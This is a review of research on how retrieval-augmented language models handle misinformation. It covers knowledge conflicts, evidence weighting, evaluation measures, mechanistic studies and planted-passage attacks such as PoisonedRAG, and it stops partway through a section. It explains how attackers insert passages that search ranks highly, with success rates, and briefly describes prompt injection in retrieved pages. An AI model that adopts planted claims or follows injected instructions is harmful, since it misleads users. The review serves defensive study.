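# Robustness of retrieval-augmented language models to misinformation in retrieved documents

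## Retrieval, memory and the problem of false passages

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. A search system finds documents relevant to the question, and software adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Developers use RAG because a model's own knowledge stops growing when its training ends. Chatbots with web search use this method, as do many assistants that answer questions from a company's files.

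Retrieval also makes the answer depend on the documents the search returns, and some of those contain false claims. Google's AI summaries once recommended that people eat rocks and put glue on their pizza, presumably because the search had found erroneous or satirical pages (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024, *ClashEval*). Robustness to misinformation is the ability to use accurate documents without adopting the false claims in others.

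### One question through the pipeline

Take the question "Who are the men's football world champions?", which comes from an example in Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), *Memory vs. Context?*. Argentina held the title from 2022 until the final of 2026, when Spain beat them. A model whose training ended in 2025 has learned "Argentina" and will give that answer if it has nothing else to go on. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe the stages by which a RAG system does better:

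1. Before anyone asks anything, software cuts a large collection of documents into short passages and builds an index of them. Usually it also turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that puts texts of similar meaning close together.
2. When the question arrives, the system may rewrite it, since a question is often a poor search query. "Winner men's World Cup final 2026" will find more than the original wording.
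3. The search compares the query with the index, by shared words, by closeness of vectors, or by both, and returns the passages that score highest, often five or ten.
4. A second program may reorder these and trim what looks useless.
5. Software pastes the surviving passages into the model's input next to the question, and the model writes "Spain".

The score in step 3 measures how well a passage matches the question, not whether it is true. A page with the sentence "Brazil won the 2026 World Cup final" scores as well as an accurate report of the game. Anyone who can add text to the collection can therefore try to get a passage in front of the model, and nearly anyone can add text to the open web. Retraining the model on new facts would avoid the search, but as Tang and colleagues note, it requires access to the model's internals, costs more as the data grow and can damage the model's existing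 abilities.

### Memory, context and three kinds of conflict

A model's memory is what it learned in training and can state without any document. It is also called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The context is the text the model receives when it answers: the question, the conversation so far and the retrieved documents.

Researchers test what a model has in memory by asking it the question without any documents. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added a check: they had each model write out the background to its answer, then gave it that text as a document and asked again. On PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata entries, the eight models changed their answers between 2.3 and 16.6 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues excluded those questions, reasoning that an answer was never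 firmly in memory if the model changed it after seeing it restated.

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between a model's memory and its context, within the context, or within the memory. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), distinguishes these three kinds.

The first is a conflict between context and memory, as when the model learned "Argentina" in training but the document gives "Spain". Xu and colleagues trace it to two main causes that call for opposite responses. The document is right if the world has changed since training, but wrong if somebody has put misinformation into the collection. Most of the difficulty of the subject arises because in both cases the model faces a document that contradicts what it learned.

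In the second kind, retrieved documents contradict each other. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, searched Google for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album and found three different answers in the first ten results: July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s.

A model's memory can also conflict with itself. The model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, because its training text contained contradictions, because the procedure that picks each next word is partly random, or because engineers later edited single facts in its parameters. This third kind of conflict gets less attention in work on false documents, but it limits how well a model can defend itself by checking a page against memory, since memory may give two answers.

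### Irrelevant, outdated, false, or an instruction

People often conflate four problems that a retrieved passage can cause. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate them. Its dataset pairs 458 queries with their Google results, and expert annotators labeled the type of disagreement, if any, in each set of results.

An irrelevant passage is on the same topic as the question but does not answer it. For "Where do peaches come from?", some results named China, while another praised the peaches from a farm in Placerville, California. The model should ignore such irrelevant passages.

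An outdated passage was correct when written. A search for the number of countries that have recognised same-sex marriage returned 35, 37 and 38, depending on the age of the page. In such cases the model should prefer the newest page.

A false passage states something that was never true. The fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* began on 4 April 2017, but one page gave the start date as 30 May, the day the season ended. Such errors can be accidental, and the model should disregard them and answer from the reliable pages. Cattan and colleagues found only five cases of misinformation among their 458 queries. They suspect that search engines push such pages out of the first ten results, though they chose their queries to cover many kinds of conflict, not to measure how common each kind is on the web. Because such cases are scarce, most experiments use planted passages, which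 are false texts that the experimenter writes and adds to what the model may retrieve. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), which reuses the 458 queries, adds a planted variant because five cases are too few to test on.

The fourth problem is prompt injection, which is text in a page that gives the model instructions, such as to ignore the user's question and recommend a certain product. Researchers sometimes group it with false information. Xu and colleagues, for example, list it among the techniques for feeding misinformation to a model. But the two need different defences. A developer can forbid a model to follow instructions inside documents and lose little, since an honest encyclopedia article has no reason to contain any. No similar rule works against false statements, because the purpose of retrieval is to take statements from documents. A ban on following instructions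 would not stop the false pages in *DRNOISE* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks for models that search on their own, because those pages contain no instructions. They look like ordinary business documents and give a wrong answer directly.

### Why the goal is not plain distrust

Models tend to follow a single document that contradicts what they know. In tests by Jeripity Venkata (2026), *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, three commercial models did so about 98 to 99 per cent of the time. A model that always follows documents can be no better than its worst source, but training a model to always hold on to what it knows would defeat the purpose of retrieval, which is to correct and update memory. On the football question, such a model would answer "Argentina" for years.

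Wu and colleagues point out that if a test contains only wrong documents, a model can get full marks by ignoring every document. They therefore measure two errors: context bias, the tendency to adopt a wrong document's answer when the model's memory was right, and prior bias, the tendency to keep a wrong memory when the document was right. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, make the same point about tools with the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. A model that trusts every tool repeats the mistake, and one that trusts none gets no benefit from having a calculator.

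Xu and colleagues complain that proposed remedies pull in opposite directions. Some methods push models to follow the retrieved context, which helps when a passage is newer than the model's memory but does harm when the passage is false. Others warn models about misinformation and steer them back to memory, with the opposite effect. A good score on false passages is therefore weak evidence for a method unless it is reported with a score on true and newer passages.

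### How much one page should count

Probability theory gives a standard for the middle course. Write the odds of a claim as the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the model sees the page, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such a page would contain the claim if the claim were true than if it were false. A ratio of 1 means the page carries no information about whether the claim is true.

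Suppose a model trained before the tournament gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that Brazil are now world champions. It then retrieves a page that makes this claim, and pages of that kind are four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. The prior odds are 1 to 9. One page multiplies them by 4, giving 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31. A second, independent page of the same kind gives 16 to 9, or 0.64. One such page should therefore raise the model's probability considerably but leave it below 0.5.

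Kawada and Kellis give the formula a rational reader would use to arrive at a ratio like 4. If a source is right with probability r, and its errors give this particular wrong answer with probability ν, the ratio is r / ((1 − r) × ν). Suppose a source is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Then ν is 0.1, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.02 = 40, and a single page raises the claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.82. If every error gives the same answer because someone is planting it, ν is 1 and the ratio falls to 4. Honest mistakes rarely agree with one another, so a specific statement from a careless but honest source is still strong evidence.

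The prior should be set as carefully as the ratio. A model should assign a much higher prior to its memory of a fact that never changes, such as the year of a battle, than to its memory of a current champion's name, which may be out of date.

Under the rule, a reader can multiply once per page only if the pages are independent, meaning that each would have gone wrong for its own reasons. An echo, a copy or paraphrase that adds no independent evidence, has a ratio of 1 once the reader has seen the original. Eight copies of the Brazil page therefore leave the claim's probability at 0.31. A reader who takes them for eight independent reports multiplies the odds by 4 eight times and reaches 65,536 to 9, a probability of 0.9999.

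Repetition can sway human readers too. When Liu and colleagues asked annotators why they had picked one of several conflicting answers, the most common reason was that most of the pages gave it. Telling a model about the copying does not always help. In the tests of *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Llama 3.2 and phi4 kept relying on the number of reports even after being told in a note that the reports shared a source.

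Many reports are neither perfect copies nor fully independent. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) analysed this partial dependence in an artificial case where one source passes on three reports, each right 65 per cent of the time. The table shows how much the three reports are worth as evidence when they agree.

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth, in independent reports |
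|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 |

An instruction to count each source once is thus correct for copies but discards useful evidence in all other cases. When the sources were independent, claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6.1-sol followed the instruction almost exactly on all 744 test items and gave probabilities further from the correct value than they had without it. A defence against repeated claims has to determine how dependent the pages are, which web pages do not report.

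### Four measures on ten questions

Studies of false passages report several rates that sound alike but have different denominators. A hypothetical test of ten questions shows how much these rates can differ. The model answers each question twice, first from memory and then with one false passage in its context.

| Question | Answer from memory | Answer with the false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | correct | the false claim |
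| 4, 5 | correct | correct |
| 6 | correct | declines to answer |
| 7, 8 | wrong, but not the false claim | the false claim |
| 9 | declines to answer | the false claim |
| 10 | the false claim | the false claim |

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Context-following rate | share of conflicts in which the model gives the document's answer | 5 of 8 |
| Attack success rate | share of all test cases in which the model states or recommends what the false source was meant to promote | 7 of 10 |
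| Conditional deference | among questions answered correctly without the false source, the share answered with its claim once it is there | 3 of 6 |
| Abstention | share of cases in which the model declines because the evidence does not support an answer | 1 of 10 |

The context-following rate leaves out question 9, where the model has no remembered answer for the passage to contradict, and question 10, where its remembered answer agrees with the passage. The rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Xie and colleagues report a memorization ratio, which is the number of cases where the model keeps to its memory divided by the number where it either keeps to its memory or follows the document. This excludes the refusal on question 6, so the ratio here is 2 of 7. Its complement, 5 of 7, makes the model look worse than 5 of 8, which counts the refusal.

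Security research usually reports the attack success rate, which *PoisonedRAG* (2024) defines as the fraction of target questions to which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. This measure includes questions the model would have got wrong without the attack, and a system that refuses every question gets the best possible score, zero. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) point out that many studies also count an attack as successful whenever the attacker's phrase appears in the answer. They read 20 answers that this method had flagged as new failures of one defence, and in 14 of them the model had mentioned the phrase while questioning or rejecting it. They recommend running every question with and without the attack and with and without the defence, so that the results also show whether the defence harms answers when there is no attack.

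Conditional deference, the main measure in *DRNOISE*, avoids the problem of question 10 by counting only questions the model answers correctly without the false page. The measure is less reliable for models that can answer few questions. One model in that study solved only about 13 of the 100 tasks without the false page, so its rate is based on about 13 questions and is hard to compare with the rate of a model that solved 96.

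Unlike a model that receives a fixed set of passages, a search agent decides what to search for, what to read and when to answer, so a false page can end its search early as well as change its answer. A browser agent also clicks, types and pays on websites for a user, so a false page, such as a scam shop, can lead to a payment instead of a wrong sentence.

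## Experiments with one contradicting document

The simplest way to test a model on misinformation is to give it one document that contradicts its memory and see which answer it gives. Researchers have run this experiment since at least 2021. In some studies models mostly ignored the document, and in others they almost always repeated its false answer. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers wrote the document and what they told the model to do with it.

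### Swapped names and invented passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number. They found a passage containing the answer and replaced every mention of it with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a sentence about the United States declaring war in 1917. The model still answered Germany when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

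The researchers tested versions of T5, an early text-generating model, that they had trained further to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly with the unaltered passage. Models trained on Natural Questions, a general question set, kept the original answer up to 20 per cent of the time, compared with up to 75 per cent for models trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news. The models rarely gave the substitute answer more than half of the time, and many of their answers matched neither the original nor the substitute.

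Larger models more often gave their original answer instead of the document's. The memorization ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15 per cent at 60 million parameters to at least 50 per cent at 11 billion. For one model, it was 29.5 per cent on questions from its training set but 1.5 per cent on new questions whose answers had never appeared there. The models were mostly repeating answers they had learned in the extra training.

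Longpre and colleagues regarded this as a fault, since a question-answering system should use the passage it retrieves. They added passages with swapped names to the training data, which cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent and raised accuracy on unaltered questions unlike the training data by 4 to 7 percentage points. This also trains a model to follow whatever passage it receives. They noted that a model's tendency to keep its original answer might give some accidental protection against poisoned search results. When they replaced a number or date with a name, the models kept the original at least 83 per cent of the time on familiar questions.

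Two years later Xie and colleagues got the opposite result by writing the false passage differently. They tested two kinds of false passage on the same eight models. For the first, they took the background text a model had written about its own answer and swapped in a different name, producing sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. For the second, they chose a false answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it from scratch, then used a separate program to check that the passage did support it. One such passage gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the French government's website as proof and places the royal palace there.

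The models mostly kept their own answers when the document had swapped names, but mostly gave the false answer when the passage was invented. Xie and colleagues also gave the models two invented passages that agreed with each other, and the memorization ratio on PopQA was between 1.7 and 15.8 per cent across the eight models. They then read 50 cases in which a model had kept its own answer despite an invented passage. Most involved common sense that is hard to override or a passage that did not directly contradict the model's answer.

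Swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage pointing to the original answer. A passage that replaces Washington with London, for example, still mentions the Washington Monument, so it is poor evidence for London even to a reader with no opinion. Human graders checked Longpre and colleagues' passages for grammar and for whether the new answer could be found, but not for whether the other facts still fitted it. An invented passage has no facts left over from an original and adds supporting details, but those details should count for little because the same author made them up along with the claim.

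### Falsehoods of different sizes

Wu and colleagues varied how far the false answer was from the truth, which neither earlier experiment did. Their dataset, ClashEval, has 1,294 questions about drug dosages, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. GPT-4o wrote each question from a source page, and the researchers altered the answer in the text. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places to three increasing degrees, turning Bob Green into Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface, for example.

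| Model | Gave the document's false answer when its own was right | Gave the document's true answer when its own was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections equally often, but GPT-4o accepted errors about twice as often as Claude Opus did. A model can therefore resist false documents without becoming worse at learning from true ones. Ignoring documents altogether would greatly reduce accuracy on the news questions, of which GPT-4o answered 8.8 per cent correctly from memory and 97.1 per cent with the correct article.

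The further the false value was from the truth, the less often models adopted it. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation, which is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 30 mg when the document gave that value, but it also adopted a false value of 45 mg. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it kept its answer of 20 mg. GPT-4o therefore rejected the larger errors but accepted a more plausible one, the kind a human reader is least likely to notice.

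Models also took the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability a model had given to the words of its own answer. Each 10-point increase in that probability went with a drop of between 1 and 4.5 points in how often the model took the document's answer, depending on the field. They turned this into a simple correction that compares the model's confidence with and without the document, relative to its usual confidence in each case, and keeps the answer that ranks higher. The correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 per cent. It also made the model keep a wrong answer from memory about four times as often, though this error remained rare.

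ClashEval also uses edited documents, as the experiments with swapped names do, but four of its six models adopted the false answer more often than they kept their own. A changed dose or date probably contradicts less of the surrounding text than a changed capital city does. The prompt also told the models to use the retrieved text to answer the question.

### One sentence against newer models

Jeripity Venkata ran the experiment in May 2026 on five newer models with 450 PopQA questions. The document was a single flat sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of *Supercock*, an obscure film by Gus Trikonis. The study compares three situations:

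- **The document alone.** The model sees the false sentence and the question. Jeripity Venkata argues that the quality of the document decides the outcome here.
- **The document after the model's own answer.** The model answers from memory, and in the next turn the user tells it that a new source disagrees and gives the sentence. Here the outcome should depend on how well the model knows the fact.
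- **An instruction that names the source to use.** The prompt tells the model to rely only on the document, or to use its own knowledge because the document may contain errors. Here the instruction should decide.

The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions.

| Model | Correct from memory | False answer: document alone | False answer: after own answer | False answer: told to use own knowledge |
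|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five models gave the document's answer every time. Changing the instruction changed how often the three commercial models gave that answer by about 90 percentage points, far more than anything else in the study did. The two models with downloadable weights, Llama and DeepSeek, followed the instruction to use their own knowledge much less reliably than the commercial models.

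Making a model commit to an answer first had a smaller effect, and only when its earlier answer was part of the conversation. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 84.0 per cent of the time in that condition, compared with 98.2 per cent when the prompt only told it what it had said earlier. DeepSeek's rate was low with its earlier answer in the conversation partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in about a quarter of its replies.

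A fact's popularity, measured by its subject's Wikipedia page views, hardly mattered when the commercial models saw only the document, but it did matter once they had committed to an answer. Claude then gave the false answer on 95.3 per cent of the least-known third of questions and 71.7 per cent of the best-known third. For Llama the figures were 84.6 and 53.8 per cent, while Gemini's rate barely changed. How often editors had revised the subject's Wikidata entry did not predict the models' answers, though Jeripity Venkata suggests it might for facts that change over time, which PopQA mostly lacks.

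The models knew only 40 to 62 per cent of the answers, so the false sentence often contradicted a guess that was already wrong. But lack of knowledge does not explain the high rates. When the prompt included the model's earlier answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 98.2 per cent of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and Claude on 93.2 per cent.

The falsehoods in this single-author study are sentences with no supporting text, so it never tests its claim that document quality decides the first situation. Its account of earlier work is also unreliable. Jeripity Venkata credits Longpre and colleagues with a rate of 47 per cent across seven models, which does not match their reported maxima of 20 and 75 per cent on two datasets. One of the four contradictions that the theory is meant to resolve is between a paper by "Augenstein et al." and one by Xie and colleagues,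 but the bibliography entry for Augenstein carries the identifier of Xie's paper. The discussion also gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6 per cent, but in the results table that is the rate for the least-known facts, and the rate for the best-known is 71.0 per cent. The new measurements are useful, but the original papers are a safer source for older results.

### When the model should ignore the document

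Whether a model should follow a document depends on what the user wants. It should report a conspiracy pamphlet's claims when asked to summarize the pamphlet, but not rely on them when asked whether they are true. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested this by keeping the facts fixed and changing the task. The model had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge alone, or report both views. Another task gave it two passages and no instruction about which source to prefer.

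The researchers first identified claims that each model made consistently across several wordings of a question while rejecting the alternative. They then wrote or selected plausible and implausible passages that contradicted those claims. For example, if a model's answer was that the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, came from a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible passage gave the gravity of Mars as the cause and an implausible one gave a dance party.

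The conflict had little effect on copying, and reduced accuracy most when GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge while seeing a passage. Accuracy on that task was 89.2 per cent when the passage agreed with the model, 71.8 per cent when it contradicted the model implausibly, and 33.7 per cent when it contradicted the model plausibly. GPT-5.2 also made errors in the other direction. When told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage was implausible than if it agreed with the model.

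This contrasts with GPT-5.5's 6.1 per cent in the previous experiment, where the model was also told to use its own knowledge, but the tests differed. GPT-5.5 saw one unsupported sentence and a warning that the document might contain errors, whereas GPT-5.2 saw a whole passage, often a real one, on questions for which the source datasets list more than one acceptable answer. The measures also differ, because a wrong choice among Sun and colleagues' four options is not always the passage's answer. Still, an instruction that works against a single unsupported sentence may not work against a plausible passage.

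Sun and colleagues found a related problem in models that grade other models' answers. A grader should compare each answer with the reference it is given, but GPT-4o sometimes marked an answer wrong because it conflicted with information from GPT-4o's training. One question asked whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The tested model also answered yes but repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong. Many studies of false documents use model graders, so this bias can distort the rates they report.

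### Model size and the wording of the question

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models on a minimal version of the experiment in September 2026. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. They were checking *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), which had used one wording and one kind of fact.

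As in 2021, larger models relied more on memory, but model families differed widely. In 17 of the 31 models, a contradicting document was less likely to override a well-known fact, though a fact's fame made no difference in the largest model, Qwen3-32B. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. It raised reliance on memory by 21 points on average in the Ministral 3 models and lowered it by 13 in Qwen3.

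Some models that appeared to follow the document had not memorized an answer that could conflict with it. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name a single author in the book questions, so they never answered from memory. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) gives the same warning about the memorization ratio, because a low ratio can mean either that a model trusts the context or that it does not know the answer.

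The wording of the question could outweigh everything else. Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0 per cent of the time with the plain question and 95 per cent of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. Stating the falsehood twice made every Pythia model favour it 85 to 97 per cent of the time. Replacing the single sentence with a fluent paragraph raised the context-following rate for all 31 models, by a median of 19 points, which supports Xie and colleagues on a much larger set of models. These tests used raw text without a chat format and allowed only ten tokens (words or pieces of words) for the answer, so the exact rates do not apply to chatbots. They do show that a context-following rate measured with a single wording is a poor guide to a model's general behaviour.

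### Attention heads that favour memory or context

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that settle the conflict. A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks transform the information at each position. Both add their outputs to a running vector at each position, and the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position.

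Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, told GPT-2 XL that the capital of France is Rome, asked for the capital, and disabled parts of the model to see which ones affected the answer. They describe three stages. Early feed-forward blocks add meaning to the words. Attention heads then carry the question to the last position. In the later layers, "memory heads" draw "Paris" from what the model has learned about France, while "context heads" copy "Rome" from the sentence.

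They then removed heads of one kind to make the models favour the other source. Across eight older models, removing context heads raised the average share of remembered answers on the capitals test from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, and removing memory heads raised the average share of answers from the context from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. If this had held generally, developers could have removed heads to choose whether a model relied on documents or on memory.

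Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) later complicated this account in *Competition of Mechanisms*. They found that the two heads that did most to support the true fact in GPT-2 small attended mainly to the false word and lowered its score instead of raising the true word's. Removing both heads cut the share of correct answers from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. At least some "memory heads" therefore work by suppressing copying, so a model in which they are active might still fail to produce the right answer.

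Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's effect can reverse depending on how the falsehood is written. In Gemma-2b, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer when the falsehood was one sentence. When it was a fluent paragraph, removing two of the four lowered that probability instead. For one of those two, the change went from +0.13 to −0.17. This is probably because each head works on the output of earlier layers, which a paragraph changes.

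Removing several components together did not work as expected either. With a fluent false paragraph, Gemma-2b gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the single best component raised this to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues therefore select only attention heads that have a consistent effect across different types of falsehood. They record those heads' outputs in one run of the model, then add scaled copies of them in a second run. This outperformed removing heads in most of their tests on six open models, but someone must still decide beforehand whether the model should rely on its memory or the document.

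A third approach is to detect the conflict itself. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of Llama3-8B to detect whether the passage contradicted the model's memory. It was about 90 per cent accurate and did best around layer 14 of 32. Predictions of which source the model would use were most accurate at layer 16. A system could in principle use the earlier signal to warn the user before it answers. However, the main test used passages with swapped names, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise incoherent text, a cue that would be missing from a well-written falsehood.

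*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes work by Minder and colleagues, who trained models to choose between context and prior knowledge and found a single direction in one layer that controls which one the model uses. In the paper's own experiments, it was easier to make a model copy from the context than recall from memory. That is a bad sign for defences, which need the model to recall from memory when the context is wrong.

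### No second source and no way to check

In all these experiments, the model has only its memory and one document. It cannot look for another source, find out who wrote the document or ask the user where it came from, as a careful person would on reading that London is the capital of Poland. A high context-following rate therefore shows that a model often follows a document it cannot check, but not whether it would check if it could.

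The falsehoods are also arbitrary. Jeripity Venkata's program drew false answers at random from the same category as the correct ones, and in one case it named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. People who spread misinformation choose claims that readers may believe and that serve some purpose, so random errors probably make a test too easy in some respects. They also make the results harder to interpret, because there is no motive behind them for a model to detect.

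A model should sometimes follow a document that contradicts what it believes. In the earlier probability example, an honest but careless source raised the probability of a claim from 0.1 to 0.82, and 0.1 is a reasonable starting point for a claim about who directed an obscure film. If the model is almost certain of a famous fact and gives the contrary claim a probability of 0.001, the same source should raise it only to about 0.04. A model that weighed evidence well would therefore accept many corrections about *Supercock* and very few about *The Dark Knight*. With the document alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 100 per cent of the false sentences about the least-known subjects and 98.7 per cent of those about the best-known. No single value for the document's reliability could easily justify both rates.

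Those answers may differ from the ones the model would give if asked what is true. When told to use its own knowledge, the same model gave the false answer only 7.6 per cent of the time, so it could still produce the right answer in many cases. It may have treated the sentence as a premise the user wanted it to accept. The prompts do not show whether a user supplied the sentence as a premise or a search system fetched it from a bad page, although the two cases call for different answers.

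## Experiments with planted passages, and defences that filter or vote

A search usually returns several passages, so a false passage may appear alongside a true one. Researchers study this case by assembling a fixed set of passages, making some of them false and asking the model to answer from the set. The model cannot search further, but it can compare the passages. Several defences make that comparison for the model without retraining it. Some choose the answer that most passages support, which works if most of the passages are accurate. Others check the passages against what the model learned in training, so they depend on it having learned the correct answer.

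### How few false passages are enough

The first studies of models given many passages at once found that the models handle disagreement poorly. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), work by Hung-Ting Chen, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi in 2022 and later studies showed that RAG systems often repeat errors in the passages, and that when passages conflict, they pick an answer arbitrarily or rely on what they learned in training. In 2023 Yikang Pan and colleagues warned of "misinformation pollution" from language models, which can write fluent false passages cheaply.

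*PoisonedRAG* turned this weakness into an attack. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then adds passages to the collection that are close enough to the question for the search to return them. In the paper's experiments, a handful of such passages was usually enough to make the system give the attacker's answer. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) reran the attack on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with questions from Natural Questions. The model answered 70 per cent of these questions correctly without any documents.

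| Planted passages | Correct answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | – |
| 1 in 5 | 26% | 73% |
| 2 in 5 | 4% | 93% |
| 3 in 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 4 in 5 | 2% | 98% |
| All | 2% | 98% |

With two planted passages among the five, the model almost always gave the attacker's answer, even though the other three were genuine. One likely reason is that a planted passage always states the attacker's answer, while a genuine passage often doesn't contain the right one. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) collected ten Google results for each of about 1,000 questions, and roughly 70 per cent of the passages did not directly contain the right answer.

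GPT-4o was more resistant. A single planted passage succeeded on 39 per cent of Natural Questions items and 48 per cent of HotpotQA items, which require facts from more than one passage. Such rates can overstate the damage. For Llama on HotpotQA, 27 per cent of answers were correct and 81 per cent of attacks succeeded. These add up to 108 per cent, so some replies must have counted as both.

### Altered passages and lost answers

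An attacker may also edit genuine passages after the search finds them, for example in a cache. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested this on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that received three passages per question. A program replaced names, changed numbers or inserted a "not" in zero to three of the passages. The fooled rate is the share of previously correct answers that were no longer correct after the edits.

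| Passages altered | Fooled rate | Repeated the altered detail | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The last two columns cover all runs, including questions the model got wrong with clean passages. They show that many of the "fooled" answers were refusals. When all three passages were false, the model declined more often and repeated the false detail less often than when only two were. But a refusal does not prove that the model had detected a problem, since it also declined to commit to an answer in 57.6 per cent of the responses that repeated an altered detail.

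Fasolino's prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. The model scored 83.7 per cent with no passages, 77.6 per cent with the clean ones and zero with three true passages on unrelated subjects, where it declined to answer all 147 times. With this instruction, the model did not weigh the altered passages against its memory, even on facts it knew.

The test used one small model and 37 distinct questions, and the uncertainty ranges are wide (from 51.5 to 92.0 per cent for three altered passages). It also corrects a kind of error that other studies may contain. In an earlier version, a rounding rule always altered at least one passage, so the published "clean" baseline included altered passages. The program also often failed to make the requested edits. When set to change a number in all three passages, it did so in only 6 per cent of cases, because many passages contained no number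 it could change. Fasolino therefore withdrew an earlier ranking of the three kinds of edit.

### Several right answers and long answers

A defence that always selects a single answer will fail when a question has two right answers. Wang, Prasad and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions, to test for this. For example, a model asked for Michael Jordan's year of birth may be given one passage on the basketball player (1963), one on the professor of the same name (1956) and one in which the researchers have changed the year to 1998. Each question has one to three valid answers, with one to three passages supporting each, plus up to two false passages and up to two irrelevant ones. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

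On this strict test, given all the passages together, Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6 per cent, GPT-4o-mini 25.0 per cent and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6 per cent. All three scored below 6 per cent when answering from memory alone, since models tend to give a single answer. The researchers also took 200 questions with two valid answers, each supported by one passage, and raised the number of false passages from one to three. Llama's score fell by 46 per cent.

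Short answers are easy to score, but many people ask for a paragraph or a page. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested long answers, with 20 web passages for each question. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the passages so that each contained at least one factual error but kept its subject and neutral tone. Some rewrites changed one fact, while others reversed a claim, left out important conditions, or invented details such as a nonexistent committee. An automatic scorer then split each answer into claims and checked them against evidence. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over four sets of questions.

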